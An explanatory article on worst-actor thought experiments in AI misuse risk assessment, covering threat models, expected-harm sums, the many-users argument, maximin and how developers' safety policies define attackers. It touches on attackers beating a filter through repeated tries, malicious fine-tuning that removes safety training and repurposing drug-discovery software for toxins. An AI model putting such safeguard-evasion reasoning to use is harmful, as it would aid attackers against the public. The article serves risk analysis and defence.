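# Worst-actor thought experiments in AI capability risk assessment

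## What a worst-actor thought experiment is

A worst-actor thought experiment is a way of assessing a capability by asking what the most dangerous imaginable user would do with it. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is used mainly to assess misuse, especially the risk that a general-purpose model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack. The answer can influence whether a developer releases a model, who may use it and which safeguards apply. The exercise is often only a sentence in a meeting or a policy document.

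In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the leading models on the test scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

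In a worst-actor thought experiment, an assessor takes that result and asks what a terrorist would do with the model. The score measures how well the model answers questions, so to judge danger the assessor has to imagine a person using it: someone who wants to kill many people, has downloaded the model, and can now consult something close to an expert at every difficult step. The assessor follows this person through to a finished attack and judges how dangerous the model is by the size of that attack. The question matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can neither watch what a downloader does nor take the model back.

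### The steps of the reasoning

Written out, the reasoning has four steps. The assessor fixes the capability (this model can do this task this well), ranges in thought over everyone who might use it, picks out the user who would do the most harm, and lets that user's result stand for the risk. If H(a, c) is the harm that actor a would do with capability c, the assessor reports

W(c) = the maximum of H(a, c) over all actors a

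and nothing about any actor except the one at the maximum. The usual term for a person, group or state that might use a capability to do harm is "threat actor"; "attacker" and "adversary" mean the same.

A test can measure a model's capability, but a high score does not necessarily indicate a danger. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The assessor therefore cannot conclude much from the score without identifying a pathway, and every pathway involves a particular actor.

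A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, by what route, with what means and against what target. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that developers draw up something very similar, called a "threat profile", before they train a model. A threat profile covers the malicious task, the actor or actors, how they would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm. A worst-actor thought experiment also contains a threat model, though the assessor may never write it down.

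An assessor cannot consider every possible user, so in practice they take the maximum over a few familiar types, such as a terrorist, a hostile state, a criminal gang and an angry loner. Anyone who writes scenarios works from types like these. The worst-actor method differs in its last step, which uses one imagined user to represent all the real ones.

### What "worst" can maximise

An actor needs three things to do harm, and the standard terms for them are capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the actor can do with all its skill, money, staff and equipment. The word also refers to what a model can do, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Intent is what the actor wants. Opportunity is what access and circumstances allow: whether the actor can get at the model, the materials and the target, and how long it can work before anybody notices.

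"The worst user" may refer to different people. The actor with the worst intent could be a solitary man with no training who wants to kill strangers. The most capable actor is probably a state with its own laboratories and specialists, which may have no wish to use them that way. The actor with the best opportunity may be an employee who has a pass to the building and no grievance. An assessor who pictures only "the worst user" can merge the three into one person with the loner's intent, the state's laboratories and the employee's access.

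It is hard to establish how often assessors do this, but their descriptions of attackers are incomplete enough to allow it. In April 2026 Zhang collected every description of an attacker in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. OpenAI's included "terrorists" and "professional hackers", which suggest a motive or a trade but don't specify means or access. Several policies do set a level of skill; Amazon's, for example, refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Yet most of the phrases leave out how determined the person is and what the person can get hold of, so a reader may well imagine a beginner with unlimited determination and resources. Zhang's survey is good evidence that developers describe attackers incompletely, but the claim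 that they then assume the missing attributes are at their maximum is an inference from those omissions.

Public arguments also move between the dimensions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. It also quotes him on unskilled "disturbed individuals", who he thinks might benefit most from AI that makes mass killing easier. The educated terrorists are alarming because of what they can already do, while the disturbed individuals are alarming because they want to do harm that they couldn't do without help.

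Those two figures differ in uplift, the amount by which an AI system improves an actor's performance over what the actor could do without it. CSIS describes uplift using a ladder and a gate. The rungs of the ladder are expertise, money, materials, staff and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI can add others. It may explain how to enrich uranium, but it does not supply centrifuges. A state weapons programme may therefore be the most dangerous user of a model yet gain little from it, while a novice may gain a great deal and still be unable to cause the harm.

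Uplift concerns an actor. The corresponding concept for a release decision is marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk above what existing models and other technologies already pose. Anyone looking for the worst user has to decide whether that means the user who would do the most harm or the user whose harm would increase the most, since these may be different actors.

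The choice has practical consequences because developers build such judgements into capability thresholds, the levels of ability in their safety policies that trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Google DeepMind defines its threshold for cyberattacks by additional expected harm, whereas OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

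### From capability times intent to a sum over actors

Defence analysts have a much older shorthand: threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to page 94 of a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Singer's own version was more guarded than the adage:

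Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about disarmament in the Cold War, and the equation describes how a threat looks to the side that fears it. Both factors, capability and intent, are that side's estimates. Because they are multiplied, the perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that intent disappeared instead, with the fall of the Soviet Union.

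The formula helps explain why worst-actor reasoning and capability testing fit together so easily. An assessor who imagines the worst actor fixes intent at its maximum. Threat then varies only with capability, so a test of what the model can do looks like a measurement of the threat.

Singer's product suits a single known rival. A model on general release has a great many users, most of them harmless, and an assessor needs some way of counting the others. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compose the risk of each type of cyberattack from four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Anterola and colleagues merge the counts of actors and attempts into a single volume of attacks, and add up the results over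 different attack pathways. The same idea, arranged by type of actor, gives

Risk = Σᵢ Nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of actors of type i, pᵢ the chance that one of them makes an attempt in a given year, sᵢ the chance that the attempt succeeds, and hᵢ the harm if it does. If actors try repeatedly, pᵢ is the expected number of attempts per actor per year and can exceed one. Intent mainly affects pᵢ, capability mainly affects sᵢ and hᵢ, and opportunity affects both pᵢ and sᵢ. NIST likewise advises developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist and their motivation, willingness and capacity.

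Some invented figures for cyber misuse show how the sum behaves.

| Type of actor | Number | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster | 50,000 | 10% | 20% | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Criminal gang | 200 | 50% | 10% | $5 million | $50 million |
| Group of saboteurs | 10 | 2% | 5% | $2 billion | $20 million |

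The risk is $90 million a year, and the gangs account for more than half of it. A worst-actor assessor considers only the saboteurs and reports $2 billion. This is the largest value of hᵢ in the table, used in place of the whole sum. It leaves out the fraudsters and the gangs. It also leaves out the number of saboteurs, the chance that they try and the chance that they succeed, as if one attack were certain to happen and succeed.

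On these figures, the saboteurs succeed only about once in a hundred years but still contribute more than a fifth of the total. Their success is an example of tail risk, a very unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it still matters. But $2 billion is neither the expected harm nor the most harm possible in a year. With 10,000 gangs instead of 200, the gangs' row alone would come to $2.5 billion.

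Marginal risk is the sum with the model available minus the sum without it. A model can raise any of the factors. Doubling the saboteurs' chance of success would add $20 million a year, and doubling the number of gangs would add $50 million. The worst-actor figure would stay at $2 billion in both cases, because neither change makes a successful attack more harmful. Risk also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which they set at one for public access through the developer's servers. The factor can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety training and build it into automated tools.

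### Three uses of the same question

People have at least three purposes in asking what a terrorist could do with a model, and an answer that serves one may be useless for another.

One purpose of a worst-actor thought experiment is to find overlooked dangers. A scenario is useful for this if it is possible and new, and its probability can be assessed later. An example is the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and co-authors, October 2026). A pre-mortem supposes that a disaster has already happened and works back to its causes, which in this case are mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. The paper sketches two hypothetical attacks. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur, which a search for overlooked dangers doesn't strictly require.

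The question can also serve as an upper-bound test. If the strongest attacker an assessor can construct cannot use a model to cause harm, weaker attackers should fail too, and the assessor doesn't need to count them. For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) frames this test as an analysis of harm under malicious fine-tuning, which is further training that shows how dangerous an attacker could make the model. An assessor can conclude less from a result short of a clear pass. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Such a result means that the model did not pass the test, but it gives no probability that any novice will succeed.

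Finally, people use the imagined attack as an estimate of risk. They treat the harm it would do as the size of the danger, and weigh it against the benefits of release, the cost of a safeguard or another hazard competing for the same money. These comparisons need a figure like the $90 million in the table, so the assessor must estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. An analyst may write a scenario to find gaps in a list of threats, and an official may later read the same text as a forecast.

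## Why assessors imagine the worst user

Assessors often start from the worst user because a general-purpose model has so many users. Hardly anybody wants to kill on a large scale, but a company that offers a model to the public serves millions of people and knows little about most of them, so at least one user probably has that motive.

### The many-users argument

Suppose that each of N users has the same chance p of attempting a catastrophe in a given period, and that each decides independently. The chance that one particular user makes no attempt is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

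1 − (1 − p)^N

If each user has a one in ten million chance of being a worst actor, the chance that a group includes at least one is 0.01% for a thousand users, about 9.5% for a million, and about 63% for ten million. Users in the largest group are no more dangerous on average than those in the smallest, so an assessor can think well of nearly everybody and still have reason to study the exception. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

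The difficulty is that nobody has measured p. The table gives the chance of at least one attempt for three values of it.

| Users | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Cutting p tenfold reduces the figure for a million users from 9.5% to about 1%, and raising it tenfold increases the figure to 63%. Assessors have almost no data for choosing between these columns. When N × p is small, the chance of an attempt roughly equals N × p, so an error in p changes the answer by almost the same factor.

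The physician John Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), used the formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many people could end it. He took p as each person's yearly chance of ending it, which makes the exponent the number of people times the number of years. The median survival time is then about 0.7/(N × p) years, or seven years if N is a million and p is one in ten million. To estimate N, Sotos searched the medical literature from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million author names on articles about genetic techniques, about 180,000 of them on five or more. He had no comparable count for p, so he tried assumed values. A 2013 model by Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalise, also assumes one in ten million a year.

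Sotos counts only people who can complete an attack, and in his model every attempt succeeds. An AI model's users are a larger and much less able group. If a million users each had a one in ten million chance of attempting an attack, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a successful attack would be 0.1%, compared with 9.5% if every attempt succeeded.

Users also differ in how likely they are to make an attempt. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accounts for this by converting each person into an equivalent number of people at a reference probability. If the reference is one in ten million, someone with a 1% chance of making an attempt counts as 100,000 people. Adding one person with a 10% chance to a million people at the reference probability would double the expected number of attempts, and a survey of users would almost certainly miss that person.

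These figures also depend on users deciding independently. If the million users came in groups of ten who always decided together, there would be only 100,000 separate decisions, and the chance of at least one attempt would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. The chance also falls if everybody's p depends on a shared condition, such as whether the attack is feasible at all. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in ten million, the average is still one in ten million, but the chance of an attempt among ten million users is 43% instead of 63%. Copycats can't change the chance of a first attack, but they make a second more likely once the first has happened.

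### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the same thought to technology in general. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

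Bostrom's leading example is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but a few would, out of hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, and they would destroy cities. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment could deter. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and it counts everyone in the residual, not just those who would make an attempt in a given year with a given tool. An assessor who used it as p anyway would be in the right-hand column of the table.

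The more damage an attack does, the more difficult it can be and still leave the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead release a biological agent that killed billions, one success would be enough, and he expects it would come within a few years. An AI model that helps people through difficult laboratory work is closer to these intermediate cases than to the bomb made of glass and metal.

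Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people might help little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a future technology. If the number could be anything from one to ten thousand, with each power of ten equally likely, then halving the number of dangerous people covers only 0.3 of the four powers of ten in that range, which lowers the chance of devastation by about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%. On this reasoning, a developer gains more by controlling access to the capability than by hoping that fewer people would abuse it.

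Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Amodei applies a similar argument to AI. He says the people who can release a plague now are mostly highly trained, with careers to lose, and seldom want to release one. A model that guided an untrained person through the work would break this link between ability and restraint. In the formula, AI would increase the number of capable people, and the newcomers might have a higher p than the experts.

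Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, which is that dangerous people may not use what the model offers them. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and might take months of patient work. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. But he still expects a serious risk once millions of people have had several years, and mentions ideologically motivated terrorists, who have shown more patience than a disturbed loner might. The objection and his reply are both about p, and neither is based on a measured value.

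### Irreversible releases and adaptive opponents

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a bad estimate of p. If misuse is more common than it expected, it can close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Ben_N (2026) points out in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* that a developer gives up most of these options when it releases the weights. The exposure also accumulates over time. At a constant yearly p, a million users over ten years produce the same result as ten million users in one year.

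A developer that overestimates the danger of an open-weight model can still release it later, but one that underestimates the danger can't recall it. This gives the developer a reason to make pessimistic assumptions before releasing the model, even when it thinks the release will probably cause no harm. The reason is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can still change its decision if it sees early evidence of misuse.

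Another reason to imagine the worst user is that attackers, unlike floods, look for the weakest part of a safeguard. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Assessors should therefore give more weight to a safeguard's gaps than to its average performance. However, this reasoning is about what an attacker will do, so it can't be used to estimate how many attackers there are.

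### Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post about making AI systems do what their developers intend. Most of his distinctions also apply to misuse by people.

Shlegeris's clearest case for assuming the worst is an intelligent opponent. If someone is searching for the one action that defeats a defence, the rarity of such actions is no comfort. He contrasts this with a process that has no hostile aim but chooses from a set of mostly bad options. Training an AI model, as he describes it, is not an attempt to produce a dangerous one, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among the possible results. If half the possible results were safe, there would be a 50% chance of a safe one. Shlegeris says he was confusing these two situations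 himself until shortly before he wrote the post.

The many-users argument mostly resembles the second situation. The risk depends on how common malicious people are, because nobody picks out the most malicious person and gives them a model, though people who plan harm may seek out models with weak safeguards, which makes the selection less random. Once a malicious user starts probing a model, the developer faces an opponent who searches for weaknesses, so worst-case reasoning about the attack is sound. The developer still needs to estimate how many attackers there will be.

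People also assume the worst because they want a solution that works everywhere. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually there is no eavesdropper. A system that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. Similarly, a developer that tests its safeguards against experts with plenty of time can reason that safeguards that stop them will also stop users with less skill or time.

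Someone may also concentrate on bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra work helps most when the odds are about even and very little when success or failure is nearly certain. On that assumption, people who think disaster unlikely should work on situations worse than they expect. This reason doesn't always favour pessimism, though, because people who think disaster more likely than not should work on situations better than they expect.

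Many improbable failures can add up to a substantial risk. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the staff who label training data and corrupt the data, but he suspects that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 39%. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that people are generally too optimistic about their plans, which is a reason to lower expectations but not to assume the worst possible result.

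Each of these reasons calls for a different answer to a critic who says a scenario is far-fetched. If there is an opponent, the assessor can reply that the opponent will look for far-fetched methods. If the assessor is claiming that the scenario happens with some frequency, they have to defend that estimate. An assessor who wants a general solution, or wants to work where effort counts most, can agree that the scenario is unlikely and study it anyway. Mary Phuong suggested a simpler division to Shlegeris, with two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the cases in which they would.

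People who confuse those questions can misread a test against expert attackers. An official may take it as evidence that such attackers are likely, and a critic may dismiss it because such attackers are rare. One reader of the post said that it had cleared up a confusion they hadn't noticed. Another complained that it was a list without a clear thread, though Phuong's division supplies much of one.

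### The drug-discovery exercise

Some dangers go unexamined because nobody has asked about them, which the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called a failure of imagination. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, describes a well-known case in which somebody did ask. The Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited researchers to a 2021 conference and asked them to consider the security implications of new technology in chemistry and biology. They included Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a North Carolina pharmaceutical company that used AI to look for new medicines.

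The researchers asked what would happen if somebody used drug-discovery software to search for harmful molecules, then ran such a search on a computer. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) says this thought experiment turned into a "computational proof". The software could propose toxic compounds as well as potential drugs. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work felt "a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's ordinary work.

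The exercise worked as a search for an overlooked danger. A question about misuse led specialists to test a capability they already had, and the result surprised them. The exercise was much less useful for estimating the probability of an attack. Experts used their own software to produce a set of proposed molecules. A real attacker would need to want such a molecule, make it and use it, and the exercise tested none of this.

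In *A different shade of grey* (2022), the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre". His objection is about marginal risk. If an attacker can already choose from many known agents, one more candidate may add little to what that person can do. This criticism bears on how much difference the harmful use would make, but it doesn't undermine the finding by Urbina and his colleagues that the tool had a harmful use its owners had overlooked.

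### Schneier's objections

*Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, begins with a conference panel at which cybersecurity leaders had to name their nightmare scenarios. They described large attacks on power, communications and finance. Schneier said his was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

Bruce Schneier objects that worst-case thinking covers "only half of the cost-benefit equation", because people imagine the worst result of an action, treat it as certain, and ignore what the action would achieve. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an instructive example because he is open about the omission. To show how a state might stop anyone from using an easy means of mass destruction, he imagines a system in which everybody wears cameras and microphones and officers review suspicious behaviour.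 He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He warns that he says almost nothing about the possible downsides and that readers shouldn't take this to mean that they are minor. Anyone deciding whether to build the system would have to weigh them.

Schneier's other main objection is that worst-case thinking replaces the probable with the possible. Because nobody can say what is likely to go wrong, people speculate about what could, and then demand proof that it won't. The companies came close to this in 2025 when they strengthened safeguards because tests could not rule out serious help to novices. Schneier thinks the method rewards ignorance, since the less people know, the more they can imagine. He adds that it suits any fear that would make a good film plot.

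Worst-case thinking can also support opposite conclusions. In one of Schneier's examples, a nuclear power station could melt down if a country builds it, but the country might run short of electricity and collapse if it doesn't. An assessor can likewise imagine a terrorist using an AI model to start a pandemic, or scientists failing to stop a pandemic because they didn't have the model.

These objections are strong when an assessor reports the harm from the imagined attack as the size of the risk. They have less force when the assessor uses it to find weaknesses, because the attack then only has to be possible. Schneier says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. This doesn't clearly favour release either, because releasing a new model is a change. The developer would then have to show that the benefits exceed the risks, though not that a catastrophe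 is impossible.

### Maximin and its conditions

Decision theorists have a more careful version of worst-case reasoning called maximin, in which the chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) gives an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Under maximin the chooser takes B, because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot.

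A could still be the better choice for someone with good information about the probabilities. Most people would accept a small enough chance of being shot in exchange for some gain, just as they risk being hit by a car when they cross a road to buy something. The case for maximin is strongest when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

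Gardiner builds on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and can hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In a paper on climate decisions, Hopster writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree only on this last requirement.

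Gardiner's requirement addresses part of Schneier's complaint, since a merely conceivable disaster no longer counts. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves some judgement of its probability. The requirement also restricts worst-actor reasoning. An attacker with a loner's motives and a state's laboratories may not exist, so an assessor who wants to rely on maximin must first show that such a person plausibly could.

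Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection doesn't apply if the probabilities are unknown. It does apply if the chooser knows that they lie in a low range, and he thinks regulators usually know at least a range. He is more concerned about cost. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of a thousand uncertain catastrophes might also have nothing left to spend on less extreme but far more likely dangers.

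Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much the chooser gives up to avoid it. A regulator can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution doesn't cause very large losses. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allowed exceptions. In some of these, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating the worst outcome, because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh a very low probability.

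Philosophers disagree about the foundations of such rules. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about the central cases and favors a variety of precautionary practices. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from giving bad outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. She considers the latter a better basis for precaution. On her account, an assessor who learned the true value of p could still have a reason to give the worst outcomes extra weight, without ignoring the others.

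### Do AI release decisions meet the conditions?

AI release decisions only partly meet the condition about probabilities. Nobody knows how many users would attempt a biological attack, but assessors can test what a model does, study past attacks and argue for a range. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Those measurements concern uplift and leave p unknown. Assessors are therefore closer to what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty than to complete ignorance, but the bounds are so wide that the chance of an attempt among a million users might be 1% or 63%.

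The worst outcomes in biology are grave enough to justify maximin reasoning, as Amodei thinks deaths could reach the millions or more. The case for it is weaker for cyberattacks. Amodei considers them much less likely to kill people, and Ben_N doubts that they pose a truly catastrophic risk on their own. A developer can have good reasons to guard against both without relying on maximin for both.

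Whether the biological threat is realistic depends on the user as well as the model. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of producing a weapon. In July Ben_N, a self-described outsider, was more worried about state programmes and small teams with laboratory access, and did not think a random person could cause a catastrophe with the models available then. A threat from a skilled team is therefore easier to accept as realistic than one from an isolated beginner.

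Because of the condition about gains, maximin supports some precautions more strongly than others. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. If few legitimate researchers lose useful help, the developer gives up little and maximin supports the safeguard. A much simpler calculation also supports it. To use invented figures, if an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of an attack by one in 10,000. An assessor may therefore not need a special rule for worst cases when precautions are cheap.

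Withholding a model altogether is harder to defend on these grounds. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Ben_N fears that broad restrictions would leave society less resilient and concentrate power among those who kept access. Withholding a model may itself lead to a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that better-equipped scientists would have contained. If both options have a catastrophic worst case, maximin no longer clearly favours restriction.

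An open-weight release is the hardest decision because the possible harm is irreversible and the benefits of openness may be large. A temporary delay does better under maximin than a permanent ban because it sacrifices less and gives the developer time to learn whether the threat is realistic. Sunstein warns that waiting has drawbacks too, and a delay that is renewed indefinitely becomes a ban. Ben_N would set different thresholds for access through a company's servers, commercial deployment and the release of weights, with stricter requirements where a mistake is harder to reverse. He would also put controls on physical steps such as DNA synthesis, because these controls could still stop an attacker after the weights were public.

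## How AI developers build an attacker into tests and thresholds

A developer that sets a threshold for releasing a model has to decide whose use of it would count as dangerous. Most large AI companies state part of this decision in their safety policies, where many thresholds include a short description of the person the company is worried about.

### Attackers in the safety policies

The most common attacker in these policies is a novice with some technical education. Zhang's April 2026 survey also found experts, teams backed by experts and, occasionally, a state. The descriptions below come from six of the policies.

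| Developer and date of policy | Attacker in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse | Attacker in cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; moderately resourced teams backed by experts | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
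| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert or expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill | None, only a task that would take human experts a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | People with a science education; experts with a PhD | Anyone from a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
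| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |

Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, specifies the skill level, time and budget of its cyber attacker, so a tester could try to reproduce the attack. Most of the other descriptions are too vague for that. A "well-resourced" group might have a hundred thousand dollars or a hundred million, and Zhang asks what separates medium skill from low skill, or what makes somebody an expert. Zhang seems to have found no attacker described in the policies of xAI, Cohere, Naver or Nvidia. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have also disclosed little about the attackers they consider, although they can't correct a model after releasing it.

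Several companies promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider their money, computing power and access to laboratories. OpenAI wants its tests to reach the high end of what it expects attackers to get out of a model. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise unless the policy describes the attacker in enough detail to compare with the test.

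Specifying an attacker can also help a company decide how well to protect a model from theft. Google DeepMind reasons that the people a model would help most with weapons of mass destruction have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing it as a cybercrime syndicate. By this reasoning, a model that is dangerous in a novice's hands may need strict controls on use but only moderate protection against theft. The conclusion would be different if the company worried mainly about states.

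Anthropic has revised its policy three times since the version in Zhang's survey. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as the current version on 2 December. It keeps the novice with an undergraduate degree but describes the attacker who develops a new kind of weapon more specifically. The example changed from a moderately resourced team backed by experts in April to a well-resourced team in July, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. In a footnote, Anthropic says it is interested in teams that would be realistic for real attackers.

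A model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The resulting weapon must also be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The same policy considers stronger attackers for AI that can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks a developer of such AI should show that it would not make even users backed by leading states, or the developer's own malicious employees, much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow it alone. The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research do not cover cyberattacks.

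### One result, several verdicts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its public model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes this as a sign that tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. It also shows how much the choice of attacker matters. Because a novice needs explanations that a state laboratory doesn't, and the laboratory could use advice that a novice couldn't follow, a test designed for one may miss what the model offers the other.

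The number of attempts a model gets also matters. Developers often report pass@k, the number of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money the assumed attacker has. The policies seldom contain enough information to answer this.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a cyberattack task on each independent try, each try costs $20 in computing, and the developer treats a 50% chance of success as dangerous. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.98^k.

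| Attacker | Tries | Chance of at least one success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder whom defenders notice after three tries | 3 | 5.9% | Below the threshold |
| Person with $500 | 25 | 39.7% | Below the threshold |
| Gang with $5,000 | 250 | 99.4% | Above the threshold |

The model is the same in every row. A developer that tested it with five tries would record a 9.6% success rate and could honestly call the model safe against the intruder, but that result would be badly misleading about the gang.

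This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when a try has worked. A hacker often finds out at once, whereas a person following laboratory advice may need to run an experiment to check each answer, so extra tries help more in cyber misuse than in biology. They don't help at all on a task the model cannot do, so using one average success rate for many different tasks can exaggerate the benefit of retrying.

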